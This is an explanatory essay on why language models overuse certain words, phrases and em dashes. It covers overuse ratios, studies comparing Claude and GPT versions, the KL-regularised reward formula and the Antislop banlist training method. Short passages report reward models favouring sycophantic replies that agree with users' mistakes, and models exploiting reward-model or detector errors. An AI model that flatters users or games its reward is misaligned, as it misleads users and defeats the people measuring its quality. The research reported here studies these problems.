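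Suppose a phrase appears 30 times in 100,000 words of model text and 5 times in 50,000 words of human text. The frequencies are 300 and 100 per million words, so the ratio is 3. But 5 is such a small count that chance could change the ratio considerably. If the human writers had used the phrase 3 times, the ratio would be 5, and if they had used it 8 times, it would be about 1.9. A phrase that never appears in the human sample has no ratio, though it may be the clearest sign of model text. Paech and colleagues, who built the filter described in the first section, reserve separate places on their banlist for such phrases.

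### Which human text to compare with

Human writers differ so much that the choice of comparison can decide the result. Boggia counted the "not X, but Y" family in short texts by three Claude models and in human writing of the same genres. The table gives some of the rates per 10,000 words:

| Genre | Human writing | Claude models | Overuse ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
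| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |

Claude overused the pattern in speeches and underused it in informal answers. Comparing Claude's speeches with human encyclopedia articles would give a ratio of 28.

These figures are only a first indication. The differences for speeches and informal answers were barely significant, and Boggia says that neither would remain significant after correcting for the seven tests run. The human speakers included Lincoln and Jefferson, whose habits may not match those of a modern speechwriter. The counting program is also unreliable. In an Italian version, 82% of the matches in model text were genuine, compared with only 17% in human text. If the English program has the same fault and misses genuine cases equally often in both kinds of text, the true model-to-human ratio could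 be nearly 5 when the measured ratio is 1.

How overused em dashes appear also depends on the comparison text. In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke wondered whether African raters had taught models the habit, and found that em dashes made up only 0.022% of the words in a collection of Nigerian English. For English in general, Goedecke cites a study that puts dashes at 0.25% to 0.275% of words in recent decades and about 0.35% in 1860. A model that used one dash every 400 words (0.25%) would be within the modern range and below the 1860 rate, but it would use dashes about 11 times as often as the Nigerian texts.

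Paech and colleagues had each model they studied write 2,000 stories from Reddit prompts. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, "shimmered" 2,882 times as often and "stammered" 2,043 times as often. For single words, the human figures came from wordfreq, a general list of word frequencies. People stammer and things shimmer far more often in fiction than in news reports or web pages, so a human novelist would also score above 1 on these words. The ratios for phrases are safer because the researchers took the human figures from Reddit stories and old books. Even so, the phrase "heart hammered ribs" had a ratio of 1,192. (The count leaves out small words such as "against" and "his".)

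### Why a small ratio can annoy more

What readers notice depends on how often a pattern appears, which can't be determined from the ratio of its frequency in model text to its frequency in human text alone. For example, someone who never asks for stories will probably never see the name Elara, which models overuse in fiction.

Suppose someone reads 10,000 words of model text a week. If people use a word once in 100 million words and the model uses it 1,000 times as often, the reader will see it about once every ten weeks. Paech and colleagues report that some models use "not X, but Y" 6.3 times as often as people do. If people use a sentence pattern 5 times in 10,000 words and the model overuses it at that ratio, the reader will see it about 31 times a week instead of 5.

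In WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, the researcher Alex Reinhart says that ChatGPT used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "palpable" 95 times as often. One GPT model also used present participles, such as "smiling" or "reflecting", about five times as often. Few users would complain about participles by name, even though their overuse affects almost every paragraph.

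Frequency alone doesn't show which patterns irritate readers either. Readers may remember two mentions of goblins in a week but overlook thirty participles. Some phrases are high on both measures. One Mistral model, for example, produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts. A developer choosing what to penalise could start with patterns that have both a high ratio and many extra occurrences, then ask readers which of them are irritating.

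### Constructions that may slow readers down

Counting phrases doesn't help much with the complaint that Claude's prose is hard to follow. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, therefore counted features that earlier research had linked to difficult reading:

- rare word combinations, including pairs of words that never occur together in a reference collection
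- stacks of three or more nouns, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator"
- long distances between words that belong together grammatically, such as a subject and its verb
- object relative clauses without "that", such as "the book the professor wrote"
- verbs made from nouns, as in "calendar it"
- lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail"

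The researchers collected 120 chats, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models. Nine were recent large models, including four versions of Claude and three of GPT-5.6, and the other five were small open ones. Another Claude model played the user in the chats and coding sessions. The researchers compared the chats with film and television subtitles, the coding sessions with posts from the question site StackExchange, and the essays with good American school essays on the same assignments.

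All nine large models used rare word combinations and paired inanimate subjects with such verbs more often than the human writers did. In conversation, most of them also strung more nouns together, put related words further apart and left out "that" more often.

The first of these results depends on the school essays, because the researchers had no other human figures for those two features. The pupils were in grades 6 to 12, and the models weren't told to write like them. In one of the counted examples, the model Kimi K2.5 wrote that an "objection misunderstands how service actually functions". An adult columnist could easily write that, so part of the gap may come from the difference between adult and teenage prose.

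The researchers also made a comparison without human text. They translated every model-written sentence into Japanese and back into English, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. "Calendar it", for example, might come back as "put it on the calendar". If a construction becomes rarer after translation, the model probably used it when a more ordinary one was available.

In all three settings, almost every large model used fewer rare word combinations. Most of the models also used fewer inanimate subjects, clauses without "that" and verbs made from nouns, and more clauses with "that". The changes were smaller in the essays, perhaps because long conversations put more pressure on a model to compress what it writes.

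Machine translation tends to make any text more ordinary, so a good human essay would probably lose some of its rare combinations too. The small Llama models are a partial check on this, since their text changed much less. Olmo 3 is another, since the effects grew from the base model to the version trained to follow instructions, and again in the version trained to reason. This fits Clark and colleagues' proposed explanation that training on maths, code and reasoning rewards correct answers whether or not people can easily read them.

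They tested part of this explanation by training a small Qwen model to turn descriptions of events into sentences. The model received a reward for a correct sentence and a small penalty for every token. It could write "knew that the answer was wrong" or leave out "that" to save a token. People use both forms, depending on the context. Without a constraint to keep the model close to its original behaviour, even the smallest penalty made it choose the shorter form more than 98% of the time. With the constraint, the shift was more gradual.

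The habit spread to other phrases with an optional "that", such as "so that", which weren't in the training examples. But it spread to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only without the restraint. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can make a model drop "that", but much weaker evidence that such a penalty produces stacked nouns or circular conversations. It doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI used one, although the idea is close to Jackson Kernion's account of why Claude's prose became dense.

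The biggest gap in this research is that nobody tested the texts on readers. Clark and colleagues infer how hard the constructions are to read from earlier experiments with other sentences, but some of the constructions they count are easy to read. For example, "Leave the job you hate" contains an object relative clause without "that", but it would slow down very few people. Researchers could test the difficulty directly by timing people as they read model answers and plainer versions, then asking them questions about the content. Developers could also use the results to decide which constructions are worth penalising.

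### How the habits change between versions

The same researchers found that Claude had improved. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and in eight of them the gap was too large to be explained by the choice of chats or essays. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, found a similar improvement using a different method.

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), the agency Graphite's original study, compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. It defines a tell as a word, short phrase or sentence frame that a model uses at least twice as often as people do and that is common enough to count reliably. The study found nearly 13,000 tells, 65% of which were each specific to one family of models.

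Some model families no longer overused the patterns they were known for but still overused others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used well-known tells such as "delve" and "landscape" 29% less often than human writers, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often. Druck told Franzen that developers probably test for certain tells and try to remove them. That would explain the pattern, but Druck called it a guess, and Graphite sees only the finished articles.

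Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), an update with the same main title, added Opus 5.5 and compared ten models on 9,974 topics. Opus 5 had used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words. Opus 5.5 used about 99% fewer, at 0.015 per 1,000 words, or roughly one in 67,000 words.

Opus 5 had been using em dashes at about the human rate, so its overuse ratio was close to 1, and a developer relying on Graphite's ratio would have left them alone. The new rate is far below the human one. Boggia argues that developers should aim for the human rate in each genre instead of removing a pattern. That seems right for em dashes if the aim is good prose, but people who want to avoid suspicion will prefer none.

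The total number of tells fell by only 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548. Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as its predecessor and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often. It used "is genuinely" 26 times less often, and "genuinely" is one of the words Anthropic had told Fable 5.1 to avoid.

The total is a crude measure. A phrase that drops from 50 times the human rate to 3 times still counts as one tell, while a phrase that rises from 1.9 to 2.1 times counts as a new one. The trend is less discouraging over a longer period, since Graphite found 3,746 tells in Opus 4, about 47% more than in Opus 5.5. OpenAI's models show no such decline. Astra had around 3,700 tells, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the tells found in either model appeared in both.

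The phrase "can help you" became more common as the dashes disappeared, but nothing else links the two changes, and Anthropic changed many things between the models. A phrase about helpfulness also can't do the job of a dash. Colons, brackets and commas can, and Graphite has published the articles, so anyone could check whether those marks became more common in Opus 5.5. If they did, in otherwise similar sentences, that would be far better evidence of substitution.

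### Two scores for the text as a whole

Graphite also measured how far each model's word choice was from that of human writers. This measure, called divergence, compares the share of the text that each word makes up. If "the" is 5% of the human words and 6% of the model's, that difference adds a little to the score, as does a difference in any other word. A score of 0 means that the model and the human writers use words in identical proportions. Opus 5.5 scored 0.052, down from 0.064 for Opus 5. Astra scored 0.109, up from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

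Such scores depend heavily on common words. With one standard formula, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, that one-point difference in "the" adds more than 30 times as much to the score as a word that people use once per million words and a model uses 23 times per million. Graphite reports the same 23-to-1 ratio for "dependable" in Opus 5.5. So a model can get much closer to human writing on this score while keeping nearly all the phrases that readers complain about.

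The other score measures mannered prose, by which Anthropic means needless metaphor and flourish. Graphite had Claude Opus 5 grade articles on 1,000 of the topics on a scale from 0 to 100. Opus 5's own articles averaged 16.75, Opus 5.5's 10.57, Astra's 7.91 and the human writers' 6.65. The gap between Opus 5.5 and the human writers was about 60% smaller than the gap between Opus 5 and the human writers.

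A person might grade the same articles differently. Opus 5 may miss flourishes that it would have written itself, in which case the true improvement could be larger than the measured one. It could also penalise metaphors that a reader would enjoy.

The two scores don't always move together. Between Opus 4 and Opus 5, Claude's word choice became closer to human writing while its mannered-prose score rose by 19%. Astra's word choice is much further from human writing than Opus 5.5's, but its use of flourishes is closer. A company could truthfully advertise either model as the more human one by choosing which score to cite. Neither score measures whether people like reading a model's writing.

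*Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the same 900 English questions to two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, without a system prompt. The average number of em dashes fell from 6.4 per reply with Fable 5.1 to about one in every 20 replies with Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2's replies were also 43% shorter, but that alone would have reduced the average only to about 3.6 per reply. Fable 5.2 also ranked much higher than Fable 5.1 among the tested models on two measures of directness.

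Yet when the firm compared the two for natural expression, it estimated that Fable 5.2 would win only 25% of the time. Fable 5.2 also fell from the 96th percentile to the 47th for how much information its replies offered. The missing dashes may be unrelated, since shorter and blunter replies can sound stiff for other reasons. Still, a model can almost eliminate its best-known overused pattern and sound less natural than before. 爱范儿 notes that Anthropic hasn't explained which change in training removed the dashes.

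Models may also be losing variety in ways that a list of tells doesn't capture. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Rios et al., 2026) compared news text from two generations of models with New York Times articles from two different years. It used measures of diversity from ecology, where a forest with ten equally common kinds of tree is more diverse than one dominated by a single kind. The newer models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions, and especially of word types, than the older ones, while the human articles had changed little.

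Only the newer models in this comparison had been trained to follow instructions, so the loss of diversity could come from that training, from another difference between the generations, or from both. This loss doesn't contradict Graphite's finding that Claude's word choice is becoming more human, because all the Claude versions Graphite studied had already received such training.

### Human writing is changing too

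The human rate in the ratio changes over time. Pew Research Center found that em dashes are about twice as common on web pages as they were in 2023, and that Oxford commas have increased by 63%. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) reports a rise in em dashes in medical research papers posted on medRxiv. If a developer measured overuse against the current web, the ratio for em dashes would be about half what it was in 2023, even if the model hadn't changed. Graphite avoids this by using articles from before ChatGPT, but it may then count a pattern as a sign of AI writing even though people have since started using it themselves.

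Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied unscripted speech to see whether people's own word use has changed. Written text makes this hard to tell because some of it comes straight from a chatbot. They collected 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts, about half from before 2022 and half from after, and searched for 34 words that models are known to overuse. Only 20 appeared, and these became about 23% more common on average. Synonyms of the words became only about 3% more common, which could be due to chance.

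The results for individual words were mixed. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "crucial" fell by 25% and "realm" by 18%. "Delve" rose by 47%, but it was initially so rare that the increase could be chance. "Align" rose by 37%, perhaps partly because technology podcasts now talk more about aligning AI with human values. Lex Fridman's show also grew from about 21% to 31% of the total words because its episodes got longer, so he and his guests had more influence on the later figures. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether exposure to AI caused the overall rise.

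Other people are trying not to write like AI. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Mezeklieva (2026) reviews evidence that "delve" became less common in research abstracts after academics publicised it as a ChatGPT word in early 2024. "Significant", another ChatGPT favourite that had attracted less attention, kept becoming more common. Some writers say they have given up em dashes, and others reportedly add mistakes on purpose. Druck told Franzen about a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had typed the em dash on a slide.

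If models learn from what people write, these tactics may not work for long. Mezeklieva tested how long people could keep finding new ones. Participants in an online experiment edited a news article to make it read more like human writing and less like the work of an advanced model that had already learned from earlier participants' edits. Mezeklieva simulated this learning by passing each edited article to the next person in a chain of up to five. A chain would stop early if two people in a row thought their edits had failed.

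All 21 chains reached the fifth person, and only 5 of the 105 participants thought they had failed to make the text more human. Three of those five were in the last round, which might mean people were starting to run out of ideas, but the numbers are too small to tell. Vocabulary became steadily less varied from round to round, while sentence complexity showed no clear trend.

This result conflicts with the expectation that people will escape imitation by becoming more inventive. Models later trained on such writing would have to use a narrower vocabulary to match the human baseline. However, the experiment had no comparison group that edited the articles for another purpose, so repeated editing in general may have caused the loss of variety. The participants also judged their own success, and no independent readers checked whether the final versions seemed more human than the originals.

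## Theory: how a slight preference becomes a habit and a penalty moves it

Models overuse some words far more than raters' apparent preference for them would suggest. Juzek and Ward's raters chose the text with more of the suspect words only 52.4% of the time, yet "underscore" became 29 times as common in a Llama model after its later training. A standard formula for reward training shows how a slight preference can have a large effect. It also predicts that penalizing one phrase will make the alternatives more common, especially the one the model already used most.

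### How a slight preference grows

A model trained only to raise its reward may stop writing sensible text, so developers usually penalise it for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new model gives. β sets the cost of each unit of KL, so a small β permits large changes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the model that does best under this rule:

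new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

The old probability is the starting model's chance of giving a particular answer to a particular prompt, and the new probability is the trained model's chance of giving it. The reward is that answer's score. exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x. Z is the number that makes the new probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

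Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude from this that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and that two answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio however long training continues.

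Suppose raters compare answers that differ only in one phrase, and prefer the answer with the phrase 57 times in 100. Reward models usually convert such choices into scores with the formula behind Chatbot Arena's ratings, without the style term. In that formula, a 57% chance of winning corresponds to a reward advantage of log(0.57/0.43), or about 0.3. If β is 0.1, the phrase's odds rise by a factor of exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20. If the starting model used the phrase in 2% of its answers, the odds were 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 0.41, or a probability of 29%.

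The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Factor by which the odds rise | Share of answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 29% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 89% |

At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent the rise because it is smaller than the gain in reward from using the phrase. Using the phrase in 29% of answers instead of 2% raises the average reward by about 0.08 and the penalty by about 0.055. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards a few answers, and that the KL penalty only opposes it.

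Juzek and Ward's 52.4% preference, if real, gives an advantage of about 0.1. At β = 0.1, that would multiply a word's odds by only 2.6, and a 29-fold rise would need a β of about 0.03. Developers do use values that small, but Meta's training also included other steps that could have spread the word. The formula therefore shows that raters' taste could have been enough to cause the rise, but not that it did. A better-documented case of amplification is OpenAI's reward for playfulness, which made its models mention goblins more often.

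The best experimental test is *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). The researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction of the change, though picking the best of several replies only approximates training.

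Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that confirms it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a riskier source of rewards than independent raters' judgements, even though users know better what they wanted.

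### How a penalty moves a habit

Suppose that where a sentence draws a contrast, a model uses "It's not X, it's Y" 80% of the time, a close variant such as "Less X, more Y" 15% of the time, and other wording 5% of the time. A developer puts the first form on a banlist and penalises it enough to multiply its weight by exp(−3), or about 0.05. The weights are now 4, 15 and 5. They add up to 24, so dividing by 24 gives the new shares:

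| Wording | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Listed form | 80% | 17% |
| Close variant | 15% | 63% |
| Other wording | 5% | 21% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

The variant is now the model's habit. It is still three times as common as other wording, because the penalty affected both equally. A developer who counts only the listed form will report a drop of almost four fifths, but a reader who dislikes both forms will still see one or the other in 79% of contrasts, down from 95%.

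Penalising both forms equally would work better, giving shares of 41% for the listed form, 8% for the variant and 51% for other wording. But the developer would have to recognise the variant as part of the same habit beforehand, when it made up only 15% of contrasts and perhaps nobody had complained about it.

### When the formula fails

The formula describes a model that has reached the best possible balance between reward and KL and can change each answer's probability independently. Real training stops before that point and changes weights that many answers share. A penalty on "It's not X, it's Y" may therefore also suppress the variant, much as the habit of dropping "that" spread to untrained phrases in Clark and colleagues' experiment. The variant would then end up below 63%. It could also end up above 63% if the model learns a general preference for indirect contrasts.

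A model may also be unable to represent the ideal mixture of answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such a model tends to collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers when β is small, because any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model. The formula would then understate how much variety is lost.

In both examples, a phrase changes the reward by the same amount wherever it appears. If the change varies, training can make a phrase more common even though it lowers the average reward. Suppose answers without a phrase always score 0, while 90% of answers with it score −0.1 and the other 10% score 0.5, for an average of −0.04. At β = 1, the odds of the phrase fall by about 2%. At β = 0.1, they rise about 15-fold, because a lower β gives much more weight to the few high-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in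 general, whether the phrase becomes more common depends on which group has the higher average of exp(reward/β), not the higher average reward. A developer who tests a reward under gentle training (high β) could therefore conclude that it discourages a phrase, then train harder (lower β) and produce more of it.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

Raters may also make models repetitive without liking any particular phrase. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that feels familiar, partly because they find it easier to process. They write the reward as

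reward = true quality + α × log(old probability)

where α is the strength of this taste and the starting model's probability stands in for familiarity. (They also include a noise term, which cancels out.) Substituting this into the reward formula gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If three openings are equally good and the starting model used them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, an α of 0.2 and a β of 0.1 give an exponent of 3. The shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. The raters didn't need to think the first opening better, only slightly more familiar.

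Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had equal correctness scores, and the researchers checked whether people rated the more probable one as more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from one large base model (a model without the later assistant training) and 0.65 using another. Moving an answer from one standard deviation below average familiarity to one above made it 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated the more helpful of the two. In four other collections, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, although in one of them the preferences came from GPT-4, not people.

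These values of α can't be used directly in the formula, because the researchers estimated them from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. With a β of 0.1, they would give exponents of about 7. For answers of 200 tokens, the equivalent of 0.57 is 0.57/200, or about 0.003, and the exponent is only 1.03. Even an exponent this small can matter, because the probabilities of whole answers differ enormously. If one 200-token answer has a log probability 0.5 higher per token than another, its reward is about 0.3 higher, the same advantage as the phrase had in the first example.

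There is good evidence of a preference for familiar text, but its cause is less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear text may be easier for a model to predict, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text could be a preference for clear writing.

The argument explains some tics better than others. It fits the researchers' example of a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and said each time that the coffee got mugged. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites further evidence that preference training narrows a model's answers. Fine-tuning on examples preserved their diversity, while DPO reduced it. But raising probabilities to a power favours whatever was already common, and the Llama model hardly used "nuanced" before its later training. A preference for familiar text therefore can't easily explain why the word became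 so much more frequent, though a preference for scholarly-sounding words could.

Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a model for several answers along with their probabilities, a remedy that needs no training. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. But the user has to choose among them, and weaker models sometimes wrote worse when given this harder task.

### When a higher score means worse writing

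A reward model only estimates what people want, although the first example treated the reward as exact. Overoptimization begins when more of the increase in reward during training comes from errors in the estimate than from real improvements.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Human judgements were too expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the human raters, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised against a small model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, the large model's score followed

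true score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of KL, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks when d is a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log d in the brackets. More comparisons gave a better peak and less overoptimization, but below about 2,000 comparisons the small reward models learned almost nothing.

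DPO skips the reward model but still has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse, which suggests that removing one known shortcut is not enough.

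Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much further a developer can go with more data. In their theory, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the amount of KL the developer allows. Once K passes log M, further training has nothing reliable left to learn from. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this pattern well. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to log M fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. A large model again stood in for people, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model.

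Comparisons of single answers wouldn't show how repetition affects a reader, however many there were. Suppose a phrase has a value of 0.3 to someone who almost never sees it, and loses 0.02 of that value for each percentage point of answers that contain it. The reader's average benefit across all answers peaks when 7.5% of them contain the phrase and falls to zero at 15%. At 29%, each use is slightly annoying, with a value of −0.28. A reward model trained on single answers would still score each use at +0.3, and adding more raters would only make that estimate more precise.

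### Remedies and their costs

A developer can **reward sets of answers**, which makes repetition visible to the reward. *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies each answer's quality by how much it differs from the others in its group. One version sorts the answers into kinds and calculates

difference = (G − k) / (G − 1)

where G is the number of answers in the group and k is the number of the same kind, including the answer itself. If four of six answers open with the same contrast and the other two share a plainer opening, the first four get 0.4 and the other two get 0.8. The method sorts answers by meaning, so a developer who wanted to remove tics would need a classifier that sorts them by wording.

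This lowers quality. An answer with a quality of 0.5 that is unlike all the others earns 0.5, while one of the four similar answers earns only 0.36 even if its quality is 0.9. A minimum standard, like the threshold in *Forty Shades of Blue*, excludes the worst answers, but a mediocre, unusual answer can still earn more than a good one that resembles the others.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of answers by the best one under each of several reward functions, then averages those scores. This encourages variety without rewarding difference for its own sake. With only one reward function, a model could still do best by writing the same answer every time. Suppose half the readers want a terse answer, half want a warm one, and the model writes two answers. If both are always terse, they satisfy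 half the readers. If the model picks each answer's style at random with equal probability, every reader has a 75% chance of getting at least one answer they like. However, the developer needs a separate reward for each taste, and a reader who receives only one answer still has a 50% chance of getting the wrong style.

Sets also have to be large to catch a tic early. In *RISE-RL* (2026), a model judge compares two sets of six answers to the same prompt for variety of expression. A phrase that appears in 29% of answers will appear at least twice in 56% of such sets, but one that appears in 5% of answers will do so in only 3% of sets. Users also ask different questions, so the set should include answers to many prompts. Generating and judging hundreds of answers for one score takes a lot of compute, and the developer must still decide which answers to penalise.

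Another remedy is to **aim at the human rate** instead of zero. The necessary penalty is

penalty = β × log(current odds / target odds)

If people use the phrase from the first example in 1% of comparable texts, a penalty of 0.37 would reduce the model's rate from 29% to 1%. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty that returns a behaviour to the starting model's rate, which is 0.3 in this example. That penalty would undo the amplification but leave any overuse the starting model already had.

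To prevent substitution, the target has to cover the alternatives too. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that is positive for outputs the starting model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often, so training ends at the chosen mixture. If people used the listed form for 10% of contrasts, the variant for 10% and other wording for 80%, the developer would penalise both forms and reward the rest. This method requires a separate human rate for each genre, because the rates differed widely in Boggia's counts. It also requires a reliable detector, since Shapira and colleagues warn that training against a noisy one can teach a model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

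Developers can also **stop early**, or raise β, which had much the same effect in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. At β = 0.3 the phrase in the first example reaches only 5%, but so would a useful habit with the same reward advantage, such as checking a calculation. To stop at the right moment, the developer needs a measure of quality that training hasn't used. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a model kept close to its starting point by a KL penalty can still exploit a reward model's errors when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but still too likely for the penalty to control.

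Finally, a developer can **renew the measure** by collecting new judgements of the trained model's answers. In the second example, these would show that the variant now makes up 63% of contrasts. If the developer then penalised only the variant, again by a factor of exp(−3), its share would fall to 8%, but the form on the original banlist would rise again, from 17% to 41%. The developer therefore has to keep testing for old faults when renewing the measure.

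Each round requires paying for new ratings and makes scores harder to compare over time. Correcting a reward model may also achieve little. Retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced average disagreement with people by only 6.9 percentage points.

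## Training experiments: removing a habit and checking what else changes

The reward formula predicts that penalizing one phrase makes its alternatives more common. To test this, researchers have to train a model to avoid a known list of habits and then study what it writes instead. Paech and colleagues did the training with Antislop, their system for finding and removing overused patterns. A later study of names in fiction looked at the replacements.

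### How Antislop turns a habit into training data

Antislop starts with a list of the words and short phrases that the model overuses most in its own stories. In the published settings for a list of 2,000 patterns, half are single words and half are phrases of two or three words.

The model then writes again with a filter running. When a listed pattern appears, the filter backs up and changes the probability of its first token:

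new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

Here s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At s = 0.2, the token becomes 100 times less likely. Suppose a user wants an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a 99% chance and the next-best word, "Mural", 0.05%. The reduction lowers "Tapestry" to 0.99%, which is still about 20 times as likely as "Mural". The filter discards any word less than a tenth as likely as the leading one, so "Tapestry" stays. In a story where many other words would fit, the same reduction would usually put "Tapestry" below that cutoff.

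Banning tokens outright does much more damage. If a model builds "catatonic" from "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" to block that word also blocks every other word that starts with the same piece. With 8,000 patterns on the list, token banning lowered the model's writing-quality score from 67.8 to 28 out of 100.

Each correction by the filter also supplies a training example, so nobody has to label anything. If the story so far reads "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model generates "Elara", the program saves the opening, the rejected name and the plausible alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". Training on these examples also avoids the filter's 69% to 96% loss of speed, which Paech and colleagues consider a worst case because few users need lists of 1,000 patterns or more.

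### The three parts of the loss

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Antislop's training method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), trains on the single token where the banned pattern would have begun. It minimises a loss with three parts.

The *preference* part pushes the alternatives above the rejected token. For each alternative, the gap is its logit minus the rejected token's logit, and

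penalty = log(1 + e^(m − gap))

where m is the margin by which the alternative should win. The loss averages these penalties using weights of (m − gap)/m, kept between 0 and 1. With the default margin of 2, an alternative that trails by 1 has full weight, one that leads by 1 has half weight, and one that leads by 2 has none. Once every alternative leads by 2, this part of the loss disappears and stops changing the model.

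A lead of 2 makes an alternative about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as the rejected token. If "Elara" had four such alternatives and no other name were possible, it would still appear about 3% of the time. So the method can make a favourite name rare without ruling it out.

The *target* part limits how far the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives can move. Small changes carry no penalty, but beyond a set distance the penalty grows with the square of the excess. The *non-target* part penalises any change to the other tokens' logits, so that learning to write "Freya" instead of "Elara" has little effect on the rest of the vocabulary.

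Paech and colleagues tested these safeguards by switching them off. With the default settings, the trained model used the listed patterns 84.5% less often, and its quality score barely changed, at 67.9. Without the target part, the reduction was 94.5% and the quality score was 39.7. A developer who only counted banned phrases would have picked the model trained with the margin raised to 16, which in effect removed the stopping point. That model used the patterns 98.2% less often, but its quality score fell to 19.6 because it had started repeating single words.

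### What DPO did to the rest of the writing

The main experiment trained Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, with FTPO and with DPO on the same kind of examples:

| Training | Patterns on the list | Reduction in those patterns | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
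| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

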